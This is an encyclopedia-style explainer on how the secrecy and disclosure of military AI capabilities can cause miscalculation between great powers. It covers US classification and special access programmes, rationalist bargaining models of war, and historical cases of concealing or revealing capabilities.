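# Secrecy and disclosure of military AI capabilities, and the risk of miscalculation between great powers

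## Military AI, classification and miscalculation: the basic ideas

Military artificial intelligence (military AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once required human perception, judgement or planning, from spotting a tank in drone video to drafting a plan of operations. The United States, China and Russia all develop it, and all three keep much of what their systems can do secret. Governments must therefore estimate a rival's strength from partial evidence, such as official announcements, reports from a war, leaked documents and files declassified decades later, and their estimates can be too high or too low. Scholars of war take such errors seriously because hidden strength can prevent two states from reaching a settlement that both would have preferred to fighting.

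### What counts as military AI

AI is harder to define than a missile or a submarine. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares it to the computer and the internal combustion engine. The paper describes AI as a general-purpose technology with many separate uses, some of which, such as recruiting and promotion, are far from the battlefield.

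Closer to the fighting, target recognition software finds and labels objects in video, radar or sonar data. Decision-support tools combine many streams of data and suggest to a commander where the enemy is or what to do next. A prominent American example is Maven, which the company Palantir supplies. Autonomous vehicles steer themselves in the air, on land or at sea, and some can select targets. Cyber tools search software for weaknesses to exploit or repair. The newest tools are general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, which military staff can use for almost any task involving text, images or code.

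CNAS expected in 2021 that military use of AI would stay limited and incremental in the near term. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to run their AI on its classified networks (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was comparing how soldiers on Maven rated ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. So some of the software on classified US systems is closely related to products that anyone can buy.

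### How classification works

Classification is the legal restriction of information to people with security clearances because its release would harm national security. In the United States it rests almost entirely on presidential orders, with nuclear weapons information the main exception, as Lauren Harper explained in September 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The basic text is Executive Order 13526 of December 2009, available on the White House's *21st Century Government* page. It sets three levels according to the harm an official could reasonably expect from disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. China and Russia also grade their state secrets in three levels.

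Under the American order, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and designated officials may classify a piece of information for the first time. They must be able to identify or describe the damage its disclosure could do to national security, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, including weapons systems, technology related to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. The government must also own or control the information, or have had it produced. A company can therefore publish its commercial model's test scores while the Pentagon classifies what the same model does in Maven.

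Anyone who copies or summarises classified material carries its marking forward to the new document. These derivative decisions account for nearly all classification. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 49 million of them, compared with 58,501 original decisions to classify.

Officials sometimes classify too much information and sometimes too little. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) described a plan to start testing an AI system for classification decisions within six months. The Air Force had earlier complained in a notice of high error rates and frequent over-classification. Josh Wallin of CNAS said in the article that too little protection can expose a capability to an adversary, while too much can keep information from allies who need it.

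To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a reason to know it. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology further through special access programmes, which impose stricter safeguards than the classification level alone would require. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), officials use these programmes when the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary protection is not enough, or when a statute requires it. The companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), arranges the programmes in tiers. Broad "umbrellas" contain compartments, which contain sub-compartments, so that a person can work on one capability without learning about related ones.

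The US government also keeps some military capabilities secret from its own officers. Regional commanders learn of a protected capability through a formal step that the Pentagon calls inclusion, and they need a second approval, called apportionment, before they may plan to use it. An American officer may therefore compare US and Chinese forces without knowing about some of the American weapons.

Special access programmes differ in how much an outsider may know:

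- The government admits that an acknowledged programme exists and classifies its details, such as the technologies and techniques.
- For an unacknowledged programme, existence itself is secret. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, gives Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, as a former example.
- A waived programme is an unacknowledged one that the secretary of defence has exempted from normal reporting to Congress. Only the leaders of the defence and intelligence committees and a few of their staff normally have access.

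A rival that does not know a programme exists will tend to leave it out of its estimate, and so underrate the programme's owner. If the rival knows about the programme but not how well it performs, it knows where to look but has to guess the performance, and the guess can be too high or too low.

Much of American military AI is publicly known but opaque in its details. The Pentagon named its partners in May 2026 and spoke of faster data analysis and better decisions, but Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* noted that officials gave no detailed account of how the tools would work. In June an executive order directed agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models, as quoted by Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The test is secret, although its existence is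 public. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that this secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

A list of contracts can also make a military look more capable than it is. One US official told Vincent that a task that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, partly because staff could not build AI agents on the Pentagon's own platform. A foreign analyst who assumed that the military made full use of every model it bought would have overestimated its capabilities.

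### Private information, mutual knowledge and common knowledge

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or intentions that the other side does not. A fact is mutual knowledge when both sides know it, even if neither knows that the other does. It is common knowledge when both sides know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which every student has heard that the teacher will be late, but each may think nobody else has. Once a student announces it aloud, nobody can still think that, even though they have learned nothing new about the teacher.

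A Cold War episode shows the same steps between two governments. On 4 July 1956 the CIA first sent the U-2, a very high-flying spy plane, over the Soviet Union. Before that flight, the plan was American private information. Soviet radar then detected the plane, and both governments knew that American aircraft were crossing Soviet territory.

Washington did not yet have confirmation that Moscow knew about the overflights. On 6 July, reports on Soviet radar coverage showed that the Soviets had detected the planes and had tried and failed to intercept them, according to *Metz, France*, a museum page that reproduces part of the CIA's history of the programme. The Americans now knew that the Soviets knew, but the Soviets could not be sure of that. On 10 July Moscow handed the US embassy a protest note with details of the routes. The overflights were then common knowledge between the two governments,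 and neither could treat the other as ignorant of them.

They were not public, since the Soviets complained in private, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. The note also did not make everything about the aircraft common knowledge. The text in *Metz, France* shows that it described a twin-engine medium bomber of the US Air Force, but the plane was a single-engine CIA aircraft built for photography. The note also left out the stretches over Moscow and Leningrad, where Soviet radar had lost track. The existence of a capability can therefore be common knowledge while its nature and performance remain private.

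### Miscalculation

A miscalculation is a deliberate decision based on a false estimate of a rival's capability, intention or likely response. Decision-makers can reason well from the evidence they have and still miscalculate if the rival has hidden key evidence.

Suppose a missile from one navy hits another navy's destroyer. If a sailor launched it by mistake during a drill, it is an accident. If target recognition software misidentified the destroyer as an incoming drone and fired, it is machine error. If the captain fired against orders, it is an unauthorised action. It is a miscalculation if the government ordered the strike because it believed that its jamming would blind the destroyer's defences and that the other side would back down, and at least one of those beliefs was false. Better software or tighter discipline would help prevent the first three, but only a better estimate of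 the rival would help prevent a miscalculation.

Machine error here includes cases, highlighted by CNAS, in which an autonomous system follows its programming exactly but still does something that no commander on the spot would have wanted.

Puscas's *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, applies the word miscalculation differently, to uses of AI that can compromise decisions on the use of force. The two meanings overlap when an intelligence tool overestimates a rival's strength and leaders miscalculate by acting on that estimate.

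A CNAS paper argues that as military power comes to depend more on software, leaders may find it harder to judge who is stronger, and the risk of miscalculation may rise. The paper adds that AI could also make military power easier to see, by helping to collect and analyse intelligence.

### Real and imagined gaps

A capability gap is a difference in military ability between rivals. The perceived gap is what one side believes that difference to be, correctly or not. Combining the actual and perceived gaps gives four cases.

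| Case | True balance | What the state believes | What this tempts it to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real gap, seen | One side is ahead | One side is ahead | If ahead, demand more; if behind, concede or hurry to catch up |
| A real gap, missed | One side is ahead | The two are level | If behind, stand firm where it would lose a war; if ahead, settle for less than it could get |
| An imagined gap | The two are level | One side is ahead | If it thinks it is behind, race or strike early; if ahead, overreach |
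| Parity, seen as parity | The two are level | The two are level | Avoid a costly fight and watch for any change |

Two rivals can hold different beliefs about the gap between them, so they can be in different rows at the same time. For example, a state with a secret weapon sees a real gap that its opponent misses. A state can also believe it is ahead when it is behind, which combines the errors of the second and third rows.

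The U-2 flights are also relevant to the third row. Many Americans in the 1950s feared that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in bombers, and later in missiles. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force credits the planes' photographs with helping the U.S. government conclude that neither gap existed.

Accurate beliefs do not guarantee peace. A state that correctly sees a rival pulling ahead may consider a preventive attack, which aims to stop the rival from gaining a future advantage.

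### How secrets come out

A government can announce a capability, choosing when and in how much detail. The announcement makes it common knowledge that the government has made the claim, but it does not prove the claim, and rivals may doubt it.

Use in combat is harder to fake, but outsiders may still learn little about the software from it. To Vima's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, states that American forces used Anthropic's Claude models in the war with Iran and in the operation against Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. A rival learns from this that the models were used, but not what they contributed or whether the operations would have gone worse without them.

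Leaks and espionage reveal secrets without the owner's consent. A newspaper leak reaches everyone at once, whereas a successful spy leaves the owner believing that the secret is safe. Under Executive Order 13526, unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information, so officials may go on refusing to confirm what a rival's analysts have already read. Courts can also force a release. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had sued to obtain.

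Rivals also combine pieces of information that are harmless on their own. Wallin warned Lawrence's outlet that faster declassification could make this easier. The executive order already lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a sensitive connection that the individual items do not.

Declassification comes last, often long after the capability has lost its military value. CIA historians wrote a secret history of the U-2 in 1992. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, the CIA published a heavily redacted version in 1998 and approved a fuller text on 25 June 2013, after the Archive asked in 2005 for a review of the cuts. The fuller text came almost 57 years after the U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union and more than two decades after the Soviet Union dissolved.

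## Why hidden strength can lead to war

If both governments would rather avoid fighting, the stronger one has a reason to correct its rival's mistaken estimate of a secret capability, so the mistake alone does not explain a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why the stronger government may fail to correct it, and much of the later theory of hidden strength extends or disputes his argument.

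### The bargaining model

Fearon starts by noting that war uses up lives, money and equipment, leaving the two states with less between them than they had before. If they could agree in advance on roughly the outcome the war would produce, both would be better off.

Fearon shows that such a deal exists even when nobody can predict the winner, provided three conditions hold. First, there must be some true probability that each side would win, and both sides must know this, even if their own estimates differ. Second, leaders must like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as a fifty-fifty chance at all of it. Third, the sides must be able to divide the prize, or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon thinks this last condition usually holds in principle, since states have sold territory such as Louisiana and Alaska, though nationalism has made land harder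 to trade.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever won. If each has a 50% chance of winning, war is worth 40 to each on average (half of 100, less 10). A will therefore accept 40 or more, and B will let A have up to 60. Both would prefer any division that gives A between 40 and 60 to fighting.

Now suppose A secretly fields an AI system that raises its chance of winning to 75%. War is now worth 65 to A, so A will accept no less than 65. B doesn't know about the system and will still concede at most 60, so no deal is acceptable to both. If B had known about it, B would have conceded as much as 85, because war is now worth only 15 to B.

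| A's true chance of winning | Least A accepts | Most B concedes, believing 50% | Deals available | Deals available if B knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 60 | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 |
| 65% | 55 | 60 | 55 to 60 | 55 to 75 |
| 70% | 60 | 60 | exactly 60 | 60 to 80 |
| 75% | 65 | 60 | none | 65 to 85 |

The middle rows show that a secret advantage can be large without ruling out a deal. No deal is possible only when the gap between the two sides' estimates of A's chances, in percentage points, exceeds their combined costs of war as a percentage of the prize. Here those costs total 20 percent, so a hidden gain of up to 20 points still leaves an agreement both would accept.

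Hidden strength is most dangerous when leaders expect a war to do little damage relative to what is at stake. An all-out war between nuclear powers would do more harm than almost any prize could justify, so even if one side hid a very large advantage, the two should still be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Such a settlement is much harder to find when both governments expect a clash at sea to stay limited, whether or not they are right.

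### Why the stronger side stays silent

If A could convince B about the AI system, A would get 65 or more without a war. Fearon therefore argues that B's ignorance alone cannot explain the war, and that the cause must include whatever stops A from telling B the truth.

One obstacle is that A would make the same claim even without such a system, because B would concede more if it believed A. B therefore has good reason to ignore the claim. In Fearon's model, when one side loses nothing by making a statement, the other makes the same demand regardless of the statement's content, and the risk of war does not change.

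Fearon's example is the crisis of July 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador to Russia that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on leaders in Berlin, who knew that Russia had a reason to sound tough whatever it intended. That dispute was about willingness to fight, but a boast about a secret weapon is hard to believe for the same reason.

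A state can make its claims more credible by sending a signal, such as mobilising troops, that a bluffing state would not want to send. Some of these signals themselves raise the risk of war.

The other obstacle is that explaining an advantage may destroy it, as Fearon illustrates with the war of 1904 between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. On 4 February the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to well over 100%. Much of the difference arose because Japan had far better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and only Japan knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army. Russia made no real concession over Korea or Manchuria in the talks of 1903 because it believed that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could not have persuaded the Russians by praising its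 own troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey (2015) doubts that states usually find it so hard to prove their strength. Soldiers and leaders have often found easy ways to show what they have. In 1887 Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador the text of a secret German treaty with Austria, which put pressure on Russia to accept his terms. If Lindsey is right, a state that keeps quiet about its strength may well be able to prove it, but may prefer the advantage that secrecy would give it in battle.

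### Arming in secret and feigning weakness

In Fearon's account the secret already exists when the bargaining starts. Later theorists asked why states create such secrets.

Andrew Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000) treats arming as part of the negotiation. As Arlt (2018) describes the model in *Arms Races and the Onset of War*, one state makes an offer, both decide how much of their income to spend on weapons, the first state makes another offer, and then either may attack. When each knows the other's resources, there is neither an arms race nor a war. When one side is unsure of the other's income and strength, they may race, but they still settle without fighting. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, conclude from this model that states that others regard as weak tend to arm in private to get better terms later.

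The record of real arms races is mixed, but less reassuring than Kydd's model. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite early statistical work that linked rapid arming to war, and a later study by Susan Sample (1997) that found the link for most arms races but not for nuclear build-ups or races between bitter rivals. These findings don't isolate the effect of secrecy, since states also arm because they already expect a war.

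Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori (2008) reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Kydd. In their model, two states start with no secrets from each other, each chooses how much to arm, and then they bargain. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, the states prefer to keep their capabilities private to get a better bargain, even when this raises the risk of war. The uncertainty comes from the states' own choices, so a single exchange of information would not remove it for long.

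A related model by Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli (2009), which Arlt also describes, helps explain why a state would want to be unpredictable. Two states simultaneously choose low, medium or high arms, and war follows only when one chooses high and the other low. If both always chose high, either could save money by dropping to medium without inviting an attack. If both then settled on medium, either could drop to low. But once both were low, one could arm heavily and attack. No fixed choice is stable, so each state varies its level, and sometimes a heavily armed state faces a lightly armed one and war follows.

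A strong state normally wants its opponent to know its strength, so hiding it while bargaining seems odd. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) examines the case of China in the autumn of 1950. Beijing wanted to keep American forces out of North Korea, yet it moved its army there in secret. Troops marched over mountain roads, hid by day, and had to stand still if aircraft appeared. In late November the American command estimated that its more than 440,000 United Nations troops faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". There were actually over 300,000 Chinese troops. General MacArthur launched an offensive on 24 November, and a mass Chinese counter-attack shattered it.

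An open deployment might have stopped the Americans, but it would also have exposed the Chinese columns to air attack. Slantchev's model includes this dilemma by letting each side decide how hard to fight after talks fail, based on what it learned from them. A strong state that demands a lot reveals its strength, and the opponent prepares accordingly. If it asks for only as much as a weak state would, it gets a poorer deal if the opponent agrees but gains surprise if the opponent refuses. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the strong state sometimes reveals its strength and sometimes pretends to be weak. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager similarly finds that states willing to fight may act as if they were not, to catch the other side unprepared.

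This makes intelligence work harder, because analysts cannot safely conclude that a rival lacks a capability just because it has not demonstrated it. Historians still disagree about the Korean case, however. Some think China wanted to fight anyway, in which case its secrecy needs no special explanation. Others think China's warnings were credible and Washington was wrong to dismiss them.

### War without secrets

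Some wars start without hidden strength. In Fearon's other main mechanism, the commitment problem, there is a deal that both sides prefer to war, but one side will later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows the difference. Suppose the prize yields 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes all of it. Both sides know that A's chance of winning is 50% this year and will be 90% from next year, when its new AI systems enter service. If B fights now, it can expect 490 (half of 1,000, less the 10 that war costs). If B waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 this year. From next year a war would be worth only 80 to B (a tenth of the remaining 900, less 10), and A will leave it no more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 180 to B, so B attacks.

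A would promise B a bigger share in later years, but B knows that A will gain by breaking the promise once A is strong. Telling B more about A's systems would not help, because the two already agree on every number. It might help if A limited or gave away some of its future strength, and Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to do so.

This is the logic of preventive attack, and it can operate alongside private information, as when B is unsure how fast A is rising. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to a race for artificial superintelligence and judges the commitment problem more dangerous. That ranking seems reasonable for a technology that could shift power quickly. The commitment problem also limits what openness about today's forces can achieve.

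### The dispute over mutual optimism

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually start when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Scholars call this mutual optimism, meaning that each side expects more from fighting than the other will concede. The worked example fits this description, but B is rather naive in it, because it never considers what A might know when A turns down 60.

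Fey and Ramsay (2007) based their objection on that question in *Mutual Optimism and War*. They imagine Alice and Bob each rolling a die and seeing only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins a point from the lower, and each player pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough to play. But Bob, reasoning the same way, will agree only with a 4 or higher, so her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore hold out for a 5. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 can also at best tie. Two players who agree only on a 6 can only tie and lose their fees, so nobody plays. On this view, rational leaders should treat an opponent's willingness to fight as evidence of the opponent's strength, and settle.

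Fey and Ramsay's result depends on their explicit assumptions that war happens only if both sides choose it and that either side can turn to a settlement procedure at any time before war begins.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied with a model in which the uninformed side knows that it may be facing a strong opponent and takes the risk anyway. Their formula can be applied to the numbers used above. Suppose B can make one final offer and thinks A may have the AI system. An offer of 65 guarantees peace and leaves B with 35. An offer of 40 leaves B with 60 if A has no system, but leads to a war worth only 15 to B if A has one. B does better with the safe offer only if it thinks the chance that A has the system is above five in nine, or about 56%. At 50%, the low offer is better for B on average (37.5 against 35), even though B expects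 it to end in war half the time.

The size of the possible hidden advantage also matters. If the system could add only 5 percentage points to A's chance of winning instead of 25, B would make the safe offer once it thought the probability that A had the system was above 20%. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, finds a similar pattern in a model of a government facing an armed group of unknown strength. The government offers enough to guarantee peace when the uncertainty is small, but is willing to risk war when it is large.

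Fey and Ramsay had already objected to models of this kind, arguing that once A rejects the low offer, B knows how strong A is and would want to use a hotline to offer more, which only the rules of the model prevent. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if A could have several levels of strength, B may still be too optimistic after one refusal. They also find that when the hotline is added to the model, a state satisfied with the status quo can stall forever, because its opponent cannot fight without its consent. The opponent then has to accept less than it could expect from a war.

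Their objection is strong in cases of military surprise, since a government can strike without its victim's consent. But it does not fully establish Blainey's claim. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, showed that where either side can start a war alone, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. Neither pair denies that private information can matter. If A has a secret AI system, A knows its own advantage, and B's wrong estimate can be enough to make the bargain fail.

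The most direct statistical evidence concerns secret alliances, another form of hidden strength, which Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub (2016) linked to a higher risk of conflict. Bearce, Flanagan and Floros (2006) associated information-sharing within military alliances with a lower risk of war, and Rauchhaus (2006) found the same for outside mediation. The two 2006 studies support Fearon's mechanism only indirectly, because alliances and mediators do more than pass on facts about weapons.

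### Misperception

Leaders may also misjudge a rival for reasons that have little to do with what it hides. Blainey blamed moods and national pride more than missing information. Fearon adds that because the world is complicated, analysts with identical facts can disagree about how a new technology would affect a battle. Under his strict definition of rationality, two people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so such disagreement counts as a limit on reasoning. This is a plausible problem for military AI, since there is little combat history against which to check estimates.

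The best-known psychological account is Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which argues that people tend to fit new evidence into what they already believe. A government that thinks its rival is aggressive will read a defensive build-up as preparation for attack and arm in response, which confirms the rival's own fears. Jervis called this the spiral model. In a 1997 model described by Arlt, Kydd showed that uncertainty about motives can produce a similar spiral between rational states. Two states that want only security but suspect each other of greed can both arm, take the other's arming as confirmation, and attack.

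The same event can often support either explanation. Germany may have dismissed the Russian warning in 1914 because it sensibly allowed for bluffing, because of wishful thinking, or because of some of each. The difference matters considerably in practice, because more evidence may not calm leaders who misread the evidence they have. Jervis observed in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that any theory of arms control must rest on a theory of why wars happen.

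In *Are You Certain?*, Schub used declassified documents on Cold War crises involving the United States to measure how certain American officials were about their opponents' military characteristics. Schub argues that certainty makes peace more likely when the available information justifies it, but can make war more likely when officials overestimate how precise their information is. Such errors are most common when the people who run diplomacy are not involved in the estimates, or when leaders have never been in combat. The documents cover only the United States, so they cannot show whether Soviet or Chinese leaders made the same mistakes.

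### When uncertainty makes states cautious

There is a respectable case that uncertainty keeps the peace. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, argue that states are on average prudent when the result of a war is hard to predict. They also criticise the usual statistical measures of uncertainty, such as the balance of power between two states, as imprecise. According to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), their own approach accounts for third parties that might join the fighting, and they find that states tend to avoid wars with uncertain outcomes.

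This can be reconciled with the secret-alliance result because the two findings concern different kinds of ignorance. If neither side knows how a war would go, both face the same gamble, and leaders who dislike gambling will give up more to avoid it, which widens the range of acceptable deals in the bargaining model. A secret alliance or a hidden AI system gives one side knowledge that the other lacks, so the two sides' demands move further apart.

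Military AI could create both conditions at once. Commanders who have never used their own systems against a capable enemy may share their rival's doubts about them, and hold back. But they may also know of a classified test that went very well. It is hard to tell from past wars which effect is stronger, partly because, as Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term*, uncertainty may be necessary for war but not sufficient, so two crises can look alike in every respect an outsider can measure and still end differently. Gartzke compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

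## Whether to conceal or reveal a secret capability

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The Soviet ambassador tells Washington about the machine only after a rogue American general has launched such an attack. Strangelove, the president's adviser, complains that the machine is pointless if nobody knows it exists. Mahnken (2020) notes in *Selective Disclosure* that Moscow later fielded a real counterpart, Perimeter, and also kept it secret for some time.

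The Soviets in Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* could have announced their doomsday machine without weakening it, just as a new tank still works after the enemy learns about it. Green and Long (2017) point out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that many modern capabilities are different because they exploit a weakness the opponent can repair. Their example is an alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korean engineers understood the flaws, they could fix them, and the United States might lose the capability.

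A secret capability can't deter anyone while it stays hidden, but demonstrating it gives the opponent a chance to prepare. Its owner could claim to have it without showing it, but the opponent may not believe the claim. In the film, an American general dismisses the ambassador's news as a "commie trick", and real governments have similar reasons for doubt.

### What proof costs

In the earlier example, a secret AI system raised A's chance of winning a prize worth 100 from 50% to 75%. Each side loses 10 by fighting, so war is now worth 65 to A, but B, which doesn't know about the system, will concede at most 60.

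Suppose A can prove that the system exists, but the proof allows B to develop countermeasures that cut A's chance of winning to 55%. War is then worth 45 to A and 35 to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 45 and 65. A deal at the midpoint gives A about 55. A does better by keeping the system secret and fighting, which is worth 65 to A, although the war destroys 20 and leaves B with 15.

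| A's chance after B's countermeasures | A's share of an even bargain after proof | A's return from silence and war | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (no effect) | 75 | 65 | Prove it |
| 70% | 70 | 65 | Prove it |
| 65% | 65 | 65 | Either |
| 55% | 55 | 65 | Stay silent |

A will therefore give up at most 10 points of its 25-point advantage to avoid fighting, which equals its own losses from the war. B's losses don't affect A's decision.

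Revealing the capability can make sense if B would be slow to counter it. If B needs ten years to develop countermeasures, A can bargain now from a 75% chance of winning and expect about 75, as long as B cannot reopen the deal later. Revealing can also make sense if A has a second secret system that would restore its chance to 75% after B had countered the first. Revealing the first system would then raise B's estimate of A's chance to 55%, and B would concede up to 65, just enough to match what A could get by fighting.

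### When states signal

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that the choice depends on whether the capability is unique and how well the rival could counter it. States are more likely to reveal a capability if they have other ways to do the same job and the rival would struggle to develop countermeasures.

| | Rival could respond quickly | Rival would respond slowly or badly |
|---|---|---|
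| The owner's only way to do the job | Conceal | Depends on how sure the owner is of the delay |
| One of several ways | Depends on what the owner would gain by telling | Reveal |

In their 2017 article, Green and Long give examples from the two extremes, one of concealment and one of disclosure. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command networks, including those for nuclear forces. Washington did not reveal it, apparently because the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive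 overhaul of their procedures and encryption.

The value of revealing a capability also depends on timing. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast episode, Austin Long said that in a major war a state will use what it has. In a crisis, a display may make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. Long thinks disclosure is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence what a rival builds over many years and the gains are easier to keep.

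Contrary to a common assumption, the theory holds that states do not always hide such capabilities. They can reveal one without losing much if they can replace it or if rivals cannot easily counter it. This only partly eases the concern about miscalculation, because states will still hide unique and fragile capabilities, which may distort a rival's estimate the most.

### Hunting Soviet submarines

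The main evidence for the theory comes from American efforts to find Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. In the 1960s those submarines had to sail fairly close to the United States because their missiles had a short range. The US Navy became very good at tracking them, and officials believed that almost no other source could give them the same warning of a major war. They also thought the Soviets could fix the problem fairly easily if they learned of it, for instance by building quieter submarines. Washington therefore guarded the secret closely.

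John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for Moscow from 1967 to 1985, and his accomplices revealed that the United States was tracking Soviet submarines. The Soviets developed longer-range missiles and moved their submarines nearer home, where they could protect them. The Americans took some time to realize that Moscow knew about the tracking.

By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of the capability, and this time Chiefs of Naval Operations discussed it in congressional testimony. Long told International Security that officials had become confident that the Soviets would have great trouble building truly quiet submarines even if they knew a lot about American methods. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow a "mountain" of American industrial power that was too high to climb. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that American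 submarines often followed Soviet ones within 200 yards, which navy officials believed was close enough to hear their missile hatches open.

The change in American behaviour fits the theory well, because officials became more open as their estimate of the Soviet response changed. The effect on Moscow is harder to establish. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Soviets had already been concentrating on quieter submarines for about ten years by 1985. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020), a review of the theory, also explains the move to home waters more broadly, by pointing to improvements in Western submarine hunting and to longer-range missiles that let the Soviets follow their longstanding preference for defence. Walker's information may have sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

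*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* uses the American record of tracking submarines and mobile missiles to argue that nuclear forces meant to survive an attack have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. If so, outside experts misjudged an important part of the nuclear balance for decades because they did not know about secret capabilities.

### Copying, and hiding the method

A rival that learns of a capability may copy it as well as counter it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed this risk in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long in *International Security*. Copying complicates the theory because a capability can be hard to counter but easy to copy. In the worked example, a copy that worked equally well for B could return A's chance to 50%, even if B had no defence against the original. Other states might then acquire it too. Green and Long's two tests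 do not fully account for copying, which matters a good deal for software.

The Pentagon defines a capability as the ability to complete a task, so Holmes suggests that a state can ease the dilemma by showing that ability while hiding the equipment's technical details. For example, it might convince rivals that it can hit ships at a certain distance without revealing how the missile's sensors and fire control work.

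American stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, may be an example. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while feeding them false information about how. Green and Long cite a 1988 CIA assessment that found no evidence of a Soviet system for countering it. The deception may have helped, but stealth was also very hard to counter. In a 1985 estimate described by Mahnken, American intelligence had expected Soviet air defences to remain vulnerable for at least another decade because of their sensors, computing and the slow pace of Soviet development.

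Partial disclosure can also lead rivals to underestimate a military's strength. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns in plain view on deck, while American ships stored missiles inside their hulls. The American ships looked weaker even though they were better.

A state may also misjudge its own secret capability, because crews cannot practise properly with a weapon they are not allowed to see. France developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, in such secrecy in the 1860s that its army had little chance to learn how to use it. According to Mahnken, the gun made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War. In classified American war games, players often have to take secret capabilities on trust, and one organiser told Green and Long that they amounted to "magic pixie dust". State A may therefore fight because it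 thinks its chance of winning is 75% when it is actually lower.

### Stealth and the three kinds of programme

Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, compares three ways of developing a weapon. A standard programme is public from the start. The American B-1 bomber, for example, was meant partly to make the Soviets keep spending on air defence. In a classified programme, the government hides a weapon, or its main features, to delay the rival's response. In selective disclosure, the government reveals something to provoke a response, and may demonstrate technology that it has not yet deployed or will never deploy.

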